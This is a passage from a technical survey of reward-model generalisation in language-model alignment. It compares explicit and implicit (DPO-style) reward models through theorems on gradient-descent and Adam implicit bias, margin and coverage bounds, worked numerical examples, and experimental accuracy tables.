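where R rotates each successive pair of entries by 90 degrees. Swapping the responses always reverses the sign. In two dimensions, the vectors (r(a), 1) and (r(b), 1) give r(a) − r(b), which is the ordinary reward margin. Three vectors of length 0.895, spaced 120 degrees apart, give the score ln 2 to a over b, b over c and c over a, and so match the two-thirds cycle exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k dimensions are enough for any table of scores among k responses, provided each score changes sign when the responses swap places.

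This flexibility doesn't make up for poor representations. If v is a linear function of the hidden representation and b lies midway between a and c in that representation, then s(b over a) is half of s(c over a), and s(b over c) is the negative of that. So b still can't beat both a and c, even though the same kind of model can represent a cycle.

Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets by having annotation criteria such as honesty and helpfulness take precedence over one another in a circle. Their model scored 100% on all four, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar reward can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 66.7%, so three of the four Bradley-Terry scores were near the ceiling, although the paper compares them to random guessing. The test used new pairs of responses from the training data, so it shows that the model can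 represent cycles but is weaker evidence about how it handles unfamiliar responses.

On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the model's best version beat the Bradley-Terry model by 7.44 percentage points with a two-billion-parameter base model and by 1.34 with an eight-billion-parameter one. Cyclic preferences are unlikely to explain these gains, because the benchmark mostly compares a good response with a bad one. The model also weights its dimensions differently for each prompt and fixes the length of its vectors, and either feature might have helped.

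To train a policy on pair scores, Zhang and colleagues turn them back into a single number per response, the response's average score against others sampled from the current policy. In the symmetric cycle, all three responses average zero if the policy produces them equally often. If it starts to favour a, the average for c rises, because c beats a, so training pushes the policy back towards a mixture. A fixed scalar reward doesn't change with the policy in this way. In their tests with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, policies trained on pair scores had higher win rates than those trained on Bradley-Terry rewards in all 12 comparisons. But they wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12.

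## Does fitting the training pairs carry over to responses with new tokens?

Suppose the preferences don't conflict, so some linear head and some unembedding matrix each rank every training pair correctly. The two kinds of reward model can still differ greatly on tokens that never appeared as training responses, as Razin and colleagues show in a simple case (Theorem 2). In that case, the implicit model gives any two such tokens equal rewards, however long training lasts. The explicit model can rank them correctly, but only if the hidden representations have a suitable geometry.

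### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Training changes only u or U and leaves the hidden representations fixed.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Some u and some U each give perfect accuracy on the training pairs.

Gradient descent then minimises the standard loss for each model, with the starting language model as the reference model. The step size η must satisfy

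η < (2/B²) · min(1/β², 1),

where B is the length of the longest hidden representation in the training data. The test pairs can have any prompts, including training prompts, but both responses must be single tokens that never occur as training responses.

The condition on η keeps gradient descent from overshooting. The second derivative of −ln σ(m) is at most 1/4 and a difference vector is at most 2B long, so the curvature of the explicit model's loss is at most (2B)²/4 = B². The same reasoning gives at most β²B² for the implicit model. Gradient descent on a convex loss with curvature at most L converges if the step size is below 2/L, so the limits are 2/B² for the explicit model and 2/(β²B²) for the implicit one. The theorem uses the smaller limit, which is 2/B² when β = 0.01.

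The paper's Lemma 3 gets the linear separability of the training data directly from the third assumption. If u ranks every training pair correctly, then u is a separator by definition, and if U does, then U − U(0) is one. The lemma therefore gives no evidence that the representations of real language models have this property. The assumption also excludes datasets that only one of the two models can fit, such as the earlier midpoint example.

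Razin and colleagues' chat experiments used only 2,000 training pairs. By Cover's count, an explicit head with D = 2,048 could fit that many pairs even if their labels were random.

### Why the training loss reaches zero

Under these assumptions, both models are ordinary logistic regressions. The explicit model's inputs are the difference vectors, and the implicit model's are the matrices β(e_y⁺ − e_y⁻)h_xᵀ.

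Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, explain why gradient descent drives the loss to zero when the training pairs are separable. For any parameters that separate the data, the inner product with the gradient is a sum of negative terms, one for each pair, so the gradient is not zero at any finite point. But gradient descent with a small enough step must bring the gradient arbitrarily close to zero, which can happen only if every margin grows without limit. The loss then tends to zero and training accuracy reaches 1.

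### Why two unseen tokens stay tied

A training pair changes only two rows of the unembedding matrix. Gradient descent moves the preferred token's row in the direction of h_x and the dispreferred token's row in the opposite direction. The softmax normaliser, which spreads the update over the whole vocabulary in ordinary language-model training, cancels in the margin.

A token that never occurs as a training response therefore has a gradient of zero at every step, so its row of W stays at its starting value of zero. If a and b are two such tokens, the margin β⟨W_a − W_b, h_x⟩ is zero for every prompt. Accuracy counts a tie as one half, so accuracy on such pairs is 0.5 before training and after any number of steps. If ties counted as errors, it would be 0.

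The tie depends on the reference model. Without it, the reward would be β ln π(y | x) and the margin between a and b would stay at

β⟨U_a(0) − U_b(0), h_x⟩.

The reward model would then keep the starting language model's ranking of the unseen tokens. If "certainly" was more likely than "nope" at first, it would still get the higher reward after training. Accuracy could be well above or below 0.5, but training wouldn't change it. Dividing by the reference probability removes the initial difference in probability between these two tokens.

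The result also requires both responses to be new. Suppose the only training pair prefers "yes" to "no". At the same prompt, the trained model ranks "yes" first and "no" last, with all unseen tokens tied in between. It correctly ranks "certainly" above "no", but it can't rank "certainly" above "nope". If both responses occurred in training and only the prompt is new, training has moved their rows and the margin is generally not zero. Im and Li proved in 2025 that implicit models can generalise well in that case.

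### Which head gradient descent finds

The explicit model has no separate parameters for each token. Many different heads can fit the training pairs, but only some generalise well, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out. Whether the model generalises to responses with new tokens therefore depends on which head training finds.

Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent selects one particular direction. After t steps the head is

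u(t) = u* ln t + ρ(t),

where u* is the max-margin separator and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln t. The first term eventually dominates, so the direction of u(t) converges to that of u*. As *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) emphasises, this limit does not depend on where training starts or on the step size, provided the step size is small enough.

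This happens because each update adds a weighted sum of the difference vectors to the head. The weight of a pair with margin m is proportional to σ(−m), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. As the head grows, the weights of pairs with larger margins become negligible relative to those of the pairs with the smallest margin, so only the smallest-margin pairs, called support vectors, end up affecting the head's direction. The limiting head is a non-negative combination of their difference vectors, which is exactly the condition that characterises u*.

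Theorem 2 follows. If u* ranks an unseen pair correctly, so does u(t) once its direction is close enough to that of u*. The test set is finite, so after some time t₀, u(t) ranks all such pairs correctly, and the explicit model's accuracy is at least the share of test pairs that u* ranks correctly.

The same argument shows that the explicit model eventually misranks every pair that u* misranks. If u* misranks all the unseen pairs, the explicit model's accuracy on them falls to 0, below the implicit model's 0.5. The theorem therefore proves that explicit models can use well-arranged representations to rank unseen tokens, while implicit models can't under the same assumptions, but it doesn't prove that explicit models always generalise better.

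### A separator that training misses

Suppose the only training pair has the difference vector d = (2, 0.1). The max-margin separator is then d/‖d‖², or about (0.499, 0.025). The head (1, 1) also ranks the training pair correctly, with a margin of 2.1. The table gives the margins of two unseen pairs under both heads.

| Unseen difference vector | Margin under u* | Margin under (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
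| (1.7, −0.3) | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| (−0.1, 1) | −0.025 | 0.9 |

The head (1, 1) ranks all three pairs correctly, but gradient descent converges to the direction u*, which ranks the second unseen pair incorrectly. The two responses in the training pair hardly differ in the second coordinate, so u* gives that coordinate very little weight. Even when some head fits both the training pairs and the new pairs, training may not find it. On these two unseen pairs, the explicit model's eventual accuracy is 0.5, no better than the implicit model's.

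The scale of the coordinates also affects how the trained model generalises. If the network multiplied the second coordinate by 10, the training pair would become (2, 1) and the unseen pairs (1.7, −3) and (−0.1, 10). The new u* would rank both unseen pairs correctly. Rescaling a coordinate changes which fitting head is shortest. It doesn't change which sets of pairs a linear head can fit, because the head can rescale its weight on that coordinate to compensate.

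Even when u* ranks a new pair correctly, the trained head may take a very long time to do so. With one training pair, every update adds a multiple of d to the head, so the part of the starting head perpendicular to d never changes. It only becomes small relative to the rest of the head as the rest grows. The next table covers three starting heads that initially rank the training pair correctly but misrank the unseen pair (1.7, −0.3). Training time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, for small steps.

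| Starting head | Training time until the unseen pair is correct | Training loss at that time |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 24 | 0.01 |
| (0, 20) | 2,300 | 0.0001 |
| (0, 30) | 224,000 | 0.000001 |

Making the starting head three times as long multiplies the training time by more than 9,000. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost every dataset, the distance between the head's direction and that of u* shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. They suggest this is why further training can improve generalisation even when the training loss is already tiny.

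### How one update affects other responses

To extend the comparison to longer responses, Razin and colleagues calculate how one gradient step on a training pair changes the reward of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. They keep the hidden representations fixed. For an explicit model the change is

Δr = ηg · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩,

where g = σ(−m) is close to zero if the training pair already has a large margin. The reward of ȳ rises if its representation has a larger inner product with that of the preferred response than with that of the dispreferred one. The tokens of ȳ matter only through h(x̄, ȳ). Since hidden representations often encode meaning, Razin and colleagues expect a paraphrase of the preferred response to gain reward even if it shares no tokens with it.

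For an implicit model, let h̄_k be the hidden representation before the k-th token of ȳ, and let h_l⁺ and h_l⁻ be those before the l-th tokens of y⁺ and y⁻. Up to terms of order η², the change is

Δr = ηgβ² · [Σ_k Σ_l ρ⁺_kl ⟨h̄_k, h_l⁺⟩ − Σ_k Σ_l ρ⁻_kl ⟨h̄_k, h_l⁻⟩].

The step thus compares every token position in ȳ with every position in the two training responses. Each comparison has a coefficient ρ, which lies between −2 and 2. For a token a of ȳ and a token b of a training response, it is

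ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a) − p̄(b) + ⟨p̄, p⟩.

Here 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, p is the next-token distribution at b's position, and p̄ is the distribution at a's position.

If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive, and similar contexts have the same kind of effect as in the explicit model. If the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, and it tends to be most negative when each token is likely in the other's context, as with "yes" and "certainly". When training raises the probability of "yes" in some context, part of the increase comes from "certainly".

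A small example shows how this can reverse the ranking of paraphrases. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses have different openings and end in "yes" and "no" respectively. The hidden representation before the last token is (1, 0) for the preferred response and (0, 1) for the dispreferred one. After the first opening, the model gives "yes" and "certainly" probabilities of 0.4 each, and "no" and "nope" 0.1 each. After the second, it gives "no" and "nope" 0.4 each, and "yes" and "certainly" 0.1 each. The paraphrases have new openings that lead to the same two representations, but end in "certainly" and "nope". The table shows how much the last token alone changes each response's reward, in units of ηgβ².

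| Response | Last token | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, in training | yes | +0.54 |
| Its paraphrase | certainly | −0.46 |
| Dispreferred, in training | no | −0.54 |
| Its paraphrase | nope | +0.46 |

The training pair's margin rises by 1.08, while the paraphrased pair's margin falls by 0.92. "Certainly" loses probability to "yes" in the first context, and "nope" gains some of the probability that "no" loses in the second. An explicit model would instead raise the paraphrased pair's margin if the two pairs' difference vectors had a positive inner product.

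This reversal can't occur with one-token responses, because both tokens follow the same prompt. If all four tokens follow a prompt with h_x = (1, 0) and the first set of probabilities, "certainly" and "nope" both lose 0.30, so the tie in Theorem 2 remains. The theorem therefore can't explain why Razin and colleagues found accuracy far below 0.5 in an experiment with paraphrases, but the update formula can.

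But the formula describes only one small step, and its coefficients change as the probabilities change. In the example, once "yes" has a probability of 0.98 and "certainly" 0.01, the coefficient between them is only about −0.03. The calculation also omits the effect of the openings, which could strengthen or weaken the reversal.

Razin and colleagues derive a similar formula for a generative verifier whose reward is the probability of "Yes". The verifier scores the same token for every response, so a paraphrase doesn't introduce an untrained row. In this formula, similarity to the preferred response has a coefficient between 0 and 2, so it never lowers a new response's reward. Similarity to the dispreferred response has a coefficient between −2 and 1, so it can occasionally raise the reward. This helps explain why their conclusions about explicit models also apply to this verifier.

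### When the hidden representations move

In practice, developers usually train the whole network, and then the exact tie between unseen tokens no longer holds. Suppose U stays fixed and the network can move h_x freely. A gradient step on a one-token pair moves h_x in the direction of U_y⁺ − U_y⁻. The margin between two unseen tokens a and b then changes by a positive multiple of

⟨U_a − U_b, U_y⁺ − U_y⁻⟩.

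This resembles the explicit model's update, with rows of the unembedding matrix in place of hidden representations. If the rows for "certainly" and "nope" differ in roughly the same direction as those for "yes" and "no", the implicit model learns to rank the new tokens correctly. So the accuracy of 0.5 comes from holding the hidden representations fixed, not from the implicit reward formula alone.

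Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the network adds architecture-dependent terms to their update formulas, and that these terms are harder to interpret. They trained all parameters in their experiments and still found that implicit models were more sensitive to wording. They take this as evidence that the extra terms don't cancel the effect of the token coefficients. The inference is reasonable for the models and datasets they tested, but they don't prove that it holds in general.

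The guarantee for explicit models also assumes that the representations stay fixed during training. The max-margin separator depends on the difference vectors, so when training changes those vectors, the head no longer has a fixed direction to converge to.

### When input embeddings and unembedding rows are shared

Many smaller language models use the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens. In these models, the first assumption of Theorem 2 can't hold for the implicit reward unless developers separate the two uses, because changing a token's row also changes how the network reads that token, and so changes the hidden representation of any text that contains it.

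This can break the tie between two unseen tokens in two ways. A token that is new as a response may still occur in a training prompt, in which case its row receives a gradient through the input side. And even if neither token's row changes, h_x may change because the prompt contains other tokens whose rows did. Chat formats make this almost certain, since they put the same special tokens into every prompt. The margin is then

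β⟨U_a(0) − U_b(0), h_x − h_x(0)⟩,

which can have either sign. An explicit model with a frozen network doesn't have this problem, because its head is a separate vector and the input embeddings stay fixed.

### When Adam replaces gradient descent

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients can move about as fast as weights with large ones.

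This makes no difference to the tie. With fixed representations, the row of an unseen token has a gradient of zero at every step, so Adam leaves it unchanged too. Weight decay, which many developers add to Adam, does break the tie, because it shrinks every row a little at each step even when the gradient is zero. If the unseen rows shrink by a fraction c, the margin between a and b becomes

−cβ⟨U_a(0) − U_b(0), h_x⟩.

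The implicit model then ranks the two tokens in the opposite order from the starting language model.

For the explicit model, using Adam instead of gradient descent can change which head training finds. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that Adam, run on the full dataset with decreasing step sizes, maximises the smallest margin divided by the head's largest absolute entry, whereas gradient descent maximises the smallest margin divided by the head's Euclidean length. Their analysis of Adam leaves out the small constant ε that implementations add to avoid division by zero.

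In the example with d = (2, 0.1), both weights have gradients of constant sign. Starting from zero, Adam therefore changes both by the same amount, and the head keeps the direction (1, 1). This head ranks (−0.1, 1) correctly, while the one found by gradient descent does not. But Adam's head gets (0.5, −0.6) wrong, with a margin of −0.1 under (1, 1), while u* gives that pair a margin of 0.23. Separability of the training pairs can't determine which optimiser will generalise better, because both fit those pairs perfectly.

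With a positive ε, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the gradients become small relative to ε. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate that if the step size shrinks as 1/√t, full-batch Adam's updates become proportional to the gradient after on the order of (ln(1/ε))² steps. This is about 340 steps for the common default ε = 10⁻⁸, ignoring constant factors. At that point the head still nearly maximises the kind of margin that Adam maximises without ε.

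Turning the head most of the way towards u* takes far more steps, and their number grows as a power of 1/ε. If the step size shrinks as 1/t, the number grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. Fan and Szepesvári note that this turning can improve or worsen generalisation after the training error has reached zero. In the example, it would make (0.5, −0.6) correct and (−0.1, 1) wrong.

These results are for updates that use every training pair, whereas developers normally use small batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam with one example per update and constructs datasets on which it converges to the same max-margin separator as gradient descent. On other datasets, this version of Adam maximises a margin whose definition depends on the data. So we can't assume that an explicit head trained with Adam on ordinary batch sizes approaches either u* or the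 separator that full-batch Adam finds.

Real training runs may also be too short for any of these limits to matter. Razin and colleagues trained with Adam in their paraphrase experiment, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for 50 passes over 80 prompts in batches of 32, or about 150 steps. Each Adam step changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so each entry of the head could change by only about 0.00015 in total. Unless the head started very close to zero, its direction would hardly have changed, and it could not have converged to u*.

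In that experiment, Razin and colleagues nevertheless found that u*, calculated from the hidden representations before training, correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models. The explicit models must have used this structure in the representations differently from the way the theorem's proof does, probably through changes to the network under the head.

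## Which further assumptions give a guarantee on new data?

A linear head can usually fit even random labels when there are no more training pairs than dimensions. If the labels of new pairs are also random, every reward model gets half of them wrong on average, so a perfect fit to so few pairs can't by itself guarantee an error rate below 50%. The known guarantees add an assumption about the size of the margin, the form of the true reward or the structure of the prompts.

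### A large margin, on pairs like the training pairs

Let R be the length of the longest difference vector and γ the largest normalised margin that any head achieves on the training pairs. The ratio R/γ is never below 1, and it is large when the data come close to a conflict. A classical argument about support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that maximise the margin, limits the error of the max-margin separator. After training on n pairs, the probability that it misranks a new pair is at most the average of

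(R/γ)² / (n + 1),

with R and γ taken from a random set of n + 1 pairs. The argument assumes that the hidden representations are fixed, that all pairs are independent draws from one distribution, and that some head always fits the labels.

We can prove the limit by drawing n + 1 pairs, setting one aside at random, training on the rest and testing on the one set aside. That pair comes from the same distribution as the others, so the chance of an error on it is the error rate on new pairs. This chance is also the average share of the n + 1 pairs that fail when each is set aside in turn, so we only need to show that at most (R/γ)² of them can fail.

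Let u* be the max-margin separator for all n + 1 pairs. It equals Σ αᵢdᵢ, where the weights αᵢ are non-negative, and positive only for pairs with a margin of exactly 1. Taking the inner product with u* gives Σ αᵢ = ‖u*‖² = 1/γ². Comparing the optimisation problems with and without pair i also gives

αᵢ‖dᵢ‖² ≥ 1 − mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the margin of pair i under the separator trained on the other pairs. If that separator misranks the pair or ties it, mᵢ is at most zero, so αᵢ is at least 1/R². But all the weights together add up to only 1/γ², so at most (R/γ)² pairs can fail.

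With n = 2,000, a ratio R/γ of 10 limits the average error to 5%. A ratio of 30 limits it to 45%, and a ratio of 50 gives a limit above 100%, which is no guarantee. With random labels, the ratio is rarely small at this sample size. The error rate on random labels is 50%, so (R/γ)² must average at least 1,000, which corresponds to a ratio of about 32. A ratio of 10 on 2,000 pairs would therefore be evidence that the labels follow some pattern in the representations.

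The same test also gives an upper bound on the average error that doesn't depend on the margin. The vector u* is a weighted sum of at most D of the difference vectors, and removing any other pair leaves u* unchanged. So at most D pairs can fail the test, and the average error is at most D/(n + 1). For D = 2,048, this bound is useless at 2,000 pairs, where it exceeds 100%, but it is 3.4% at 60,000.

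Both limits hold on average over possible training sets, so a particular set can do worse. They also require independent pairs, and the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses are far from independent. They apply only to the max-margin separator, which a short training run may not reach.

For one-token responses, the argument also covers the implicit model, with its input matrices in place of the difference vectors. Suppose no token occurs in more than one pair and all the prompts have representations of the same length. The input matrices are then orthogonal, so γ equals R/√(n + 1) and the limit on the error is 1, however many pairs there are. This agrees with Theorem 2, because each new pair again consists of unseen tokens and ends in a tie, which counts as a failure in this limit.

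### Why the limit lapses under a shift

If the new pairs come from a different distribution, the pair set aside in the argument no longer represents them. If no kind of pair is more than three times as common among the new pairs as in the training distribution, the error rate can at most triple, for example from 5% to 15%. But translating into French or switching from chat to code produces responses that had almost no chance of occurring in training. There is then no such limit on how much more common a kind of pair can become, and the error rate can take any value.

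A margin still gives a little protection against rewording. When R/γ is 10, a training pair's difference vector can move by up to a tenth of the length of the longest training difference vector before the pair's ranking can flip. Whether a paraphrase stays within this distance depends on the network and can't be determined from the training pairs alone.

Real reward models often fail when their inputs are reworded. *reWordBench* (2025) transformed inputs in ways that should not change how responses are ranked, and leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy, sometimes falling well below 50%. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved this loss of accuracy on a hard set of chat comparisons. The model also became more robust to other kinds of transformation, although training on paraphrases gives no guarantee for changes that the training data doesn't include.

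### Margins that grow because the representations grow

When training also changes the network, a large margin is much weaker evidence of low error on new pairs. A flexible enough network could give every training pair the same difference vector, even with random labels. Then R/γ would be 1 and the formula would give an error bound of 1/(n + 1), although the true error rate is 50%. The formula doesn't apply because training without one of the pairs would have produced different representations. So training the whole network and then measuring R/γ on the same pairs doesn't give a valid bound on the error rate.

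Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, examine how margins grow in practice. They write the margin as

m = ‖u‖ · ‖d‖ · cos ψ,

where d is the difference vector and ψ is its angle to the head. In six Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters, the head started with a length of about 1 and stayed near it. The gradient for the head has length σ(−m)‖d‖. Early in training this is small because the representations of the two responses lie close together, and later it is small because the margin is large. The loss therefore falls mostly through longer difference vectors and smaller angles.

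Only the angle affects whether a pair is ranked correctly. Scaling all representations equally changes neither R/γ nor any ranking, but uneven growth can increase R/γ. If the longest difference vector grows from 1 to 5 while γ stays at 0.2, R/γ rises from 5 to 25 and the error bound becomes 25 times as high. In the two three-billion-parameter models that Hong and colleagues tracked, the difference vectors grew longer on average during training and their lengths became more spread out, with a growing tail of very long vectors.

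They argue that this spread in the lengths of hidden representations is the main cause of over-optimisation, meaning that accuracy keeps rising on familiar data but stalls or falls elsewhere. To reduce the spread, they add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant times the square of the batch's average reward. They trained on 51,200 UltraFeedback examples with responses from 17 language models, then tested on both familiar and new prompts, with responses from either the same 17 models or four others. The penalty reduced the spread and did better than the baselines in all four combinations. The correct rankings came from another reward model, ArmoRM, rather than from people.

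This is decent evidence that the remedy works but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The penalty doesn't limit margins directly, since a batch with rewards of 10 and −10 averages zero and incurs no penalty. The penalty may also change training in ways other than reducing the spread, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

### A true reward that is linear in known features

Another way to get a guarantee is to assume that a linear head describes people's preferences outside the training set as well as in it. People then prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(⟨u_true, d⟩) for some true head u_true. Labels are noisy under this assumption, so the training pairs needn't be separable. The usual estimate of u_true is the maximum-likelihood estimate û, which is the head that minimises the standard loss.

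Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this estimate converges if the heads and features have bounded length. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨û − u_true, dᵢ⟩² ≤ (D + ln(1/δ)) / (κ²n).

The left side is the average squared error of the estimated margins on the training pairs. The constant κ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)) is the slope of the sigmoid at M, the largest margin that the assumptions allow. It is about 0.2 for M = 1 and 0.007 for M = 5, so the same guarantee needs nearly 900 times as many pairs when M = 5. When people almost always agree, a label reveals little about how strong their preference is.

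How well û predicts the margin of a new pair depends on the direction of that pair's difference vector. Suppose D is 2, and of 10,000 training pairs, 9,900 have the difference vector (1, 0) and 100 have (0, 1). The limit on the error is then about ten times as large for a new pair with difference vector (0, 1) as for one with (1, 0). If no training pair differed in the second coordinate, the data would not determine that coordinate's weight. Coverage is the extent to which the training pairs vary along the directions in which new pairs differ.

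The guarantee depends more on coverage than on whether the new pairs resemble the old ones. If the difference vector for a question about code is a combination of well-covered directions from chat data, the guarantee extends to that question. Margin bounds don't extend in this way. This requires assuming that the same linear rule holds for code and chat, which preference data from chat can't confirm. The assumption is false in the earlier example where the best response lies midway between two worse ones.

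For an implicit model with one-token responses, the weights to estimate are the entries of the unembedding matrix. The training data do not cover the direction given by an unseen token's row, so the bound gives no guarantee for comparisons between two unseen tokens, even if the true reward has exactly the assumed form.

### Why a good estimate can still mislead a policy

Low average error on the training pairs doesn't make it safe to pick the response with the highest estimated reward. Suppose three responses, a, b and c, each have their own feature, so that any rewards are linear in the features. The true reward is 1 for a and 0 for b and c. Developers compare a with b thousands of times but a with c only once.

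By chance, c wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts c as far above a as the limit on the head's length allows. A policy that always picks the highest estimated reward then produces c and loses one unit of true reward. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, and more comparisons between a and b don't reduce it. Accuracy on pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training data would hardly reveal the problem, because so few of them include c.

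Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward can fail in this way however many comparisons there are. They instead recommend a pessimistic policy, which is the candidate with the highest worst-case reward. A candidate's worst-case reward is its lowest reward, relative to a fixed reference point, under any head compatible with the data. In the example, with a as the reference, a single comparison does not rule out that c is far worse than a, so the pessimistic policy chooses a.

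The data then need to cover only the direction that matters for the best policy, and can contain few comparisons with bad responses. But if c were the best response, the pessimistic policy would keep producing a until someone collected more comparisons with c.

The same theory covers rankings of several responses. Developers can split each ranking into pairs, as the InstructGPT developers did, or fit the probability of the whole ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge, and that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient with a lot of data.

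### New prompts with familiar answers

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a guarantee for the implicit model that uses how prompts cluster by topic, which neither argument so far does. It covers new prompts whose possible answers already occurred in training. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024), explains the idea with Anthropic's persona dataset. For each persona, such as "risk-averse", the dataset has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. Each prompt asks whether the model would say one of these statements, and the preferred answer is "Yes" if the statement fits the persona and "No" otherwise.

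The theory keeps the network fixed, trains only the unembedding matrix and uses one-token responses. It assumes K values, such as personas, with Q examples each. It also assumes that every prompt's representation has a part common to all prompts and a part specific to its value, and that the specific parts of different values are orthogonal. Im and Li checked this on Llama-3.1-8B. The average representations of different personas were very similar, but nearly orthogonal after subtracting the common part.

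During training, the margin of a new pair with prompt x and responses y⁺ and y⁻ grows at a rate proportional to

(β²/N) Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) · ⟨e_y⁺ − e_y⁻, e_yᵢ⁺ − e_yᵢ⁻⟩ · ⟨h_x, h_xᵢ⟩,

where the sum runs over the N training pairs. The middle factor compares the answers. It is 2 if the training pair has the same preferred and dispreferred tokens as the new pair, −2 if they are swapped, and 0 if the two pairs have no token in common.

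Suppose a new statement that fits its persona has the representation s + a, where s is the common part and a the specific part, and a statement that doesn't fit has s − a. If half the training statements fit, the contributions of s cancel, because "Yes" pairs push the margin up by as much as "No" pairs push it down. The margin then starts growing at a rate of β²‖a‖²/K, where K is the number of values. It is positive from the first update, but it grows more slowly the more values there are, since only one Kth of the data concerns this persona.

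The common part cancels because the preferred answers are balanced between "Yes" and "No". If 60% of them were "Yes" for every persona, it would no longer cancel. The first updates would then rank "Yes" above "No" even for statements that don't fit the persona, if ‖s‖² exceeds 5‖a‖²/K.

Im and Li prove that after a limited amount of training, every training margin is positive and the error on new prompts from the same distribution is at most

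2KQ²e^(−Q/45).

This falls to 5% at about 880 examples per value for ten values, and at about 995 per value for 100 values. The number per value grows only with the logarithm of K, because each value's contribution to the error shrinks exponentially as Q rises, but the total still rises from about 8,800 examples to 99,500. These figures are more useful for seeing how the requirement scales than for choosing the size of a training set. The theorem holds only with a certain probability over the draw of the training set, and at around 875 examples per value its lower bound on that probability is not above zero.

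In this theorem, training stops while the margins are still at most ln 3. Each pair then has a weight σ(−m) between 1/4 and 1/2, so all the pairs continue to influence the matrix, whereas in the limit that Theorem 2 describes for explicit models, a few pairs with the smallest margins determine the direction. With β = 0.1, the cap also means that the dispreferred answer remains more likely than the preferred one if the reference model favours it by a factor of more than 3¹⁰ (about 59,000).

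The result is compatible with the tie between unseen tokens, which follows from the same growth formula. If neither answer occurred in training, the middle factor is zero in every term. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "Certainly" and "Nope" at test time would therefore remove the guarantee.

In experiments with 1 to 16 personas, Im and Li found that margins grew more slowly as the number of personas rose, whether they trained the last layer or the whole network. Test margins closely followed training margins. When they fully trained three models with seven to eight billion parameters, test error rose almost linearly with the number of personas. These results support the predicted direction of the effect but don't test the exponential formula. Im and Li give no guarantee for longer responses or for prompts from a different distribution.

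Their later paper, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, extends the finite-training analysis to wrong and uncertain labels, and to other losses such as IPO. A wrong label reverses the sign of that pair's contribution, so if a random 20% of labels are wrong, a new pair's margin initially grows, on average, at 60% (80% minus 20%) of the rate it would with correct labels. The margin still grows in the right direction on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but random variation between training sets can more easily outweigh this growth.

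### The assumptions compared

Every guarantee in the table takes the hidden representations as fixed.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Reward model | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some head fits the training pairs, and there are at most D of them | none | explicit | any |
| The pairs are separable with a large margin | average error at most (R/γ)²/(n + 1) | max-margin separator, explicit or one-token implicit | same distribution |
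| The pairs are separable and far outnumber the dimensions | average error at most D/(n + 1) | max-margin explicit head | same distribution |
| The max-margin separator ranks the new pairs correctly | correct ranking after enough training | explicit, trained by gradient descent | one-token responses, including unseen tokens |
| The true reward is linear and the data cover the relevant directions | error in the margin shrinks as 1/√n | explicit, maximum likelihood | any pair in a covered direction |
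| Prompts cluster by value and the same one-token answers recur | error at most 2KQ²e^(−Q/45), with a stated probability | implicit, trained for a limited time | new prompts from the same distribution, with familiar answers |

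## What do experiments with trained reward models show?

Those guarantees apply when the hidden representations are fixed, but developers usually train the whole network. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether explicit and implicit reward models still generalise differently.

### A first comparison in 2024

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* appeared in November 2024, before Razin and colleagues proposed their explanation. The researchers trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each of three instruction-tuned language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on one of three preference datasets. They then tested both on new examples from that dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows their accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three language models.

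| Training data | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

Explicit and implicit reward models did about equally well on test data from the dataset they were trained on. On the other datasets, the explicit model had the higher average in all nine combinations of language model and training set, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. This was true even when the implicit model did better on the training dataset. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit model led by 3.6 points on HH-RLHF but trailed by an average of 2.0 on the others. The implicit model did better on some individual datasets. With Gemma-2B, it led in 4 of the 15 pairings of a training set with a different test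 set.

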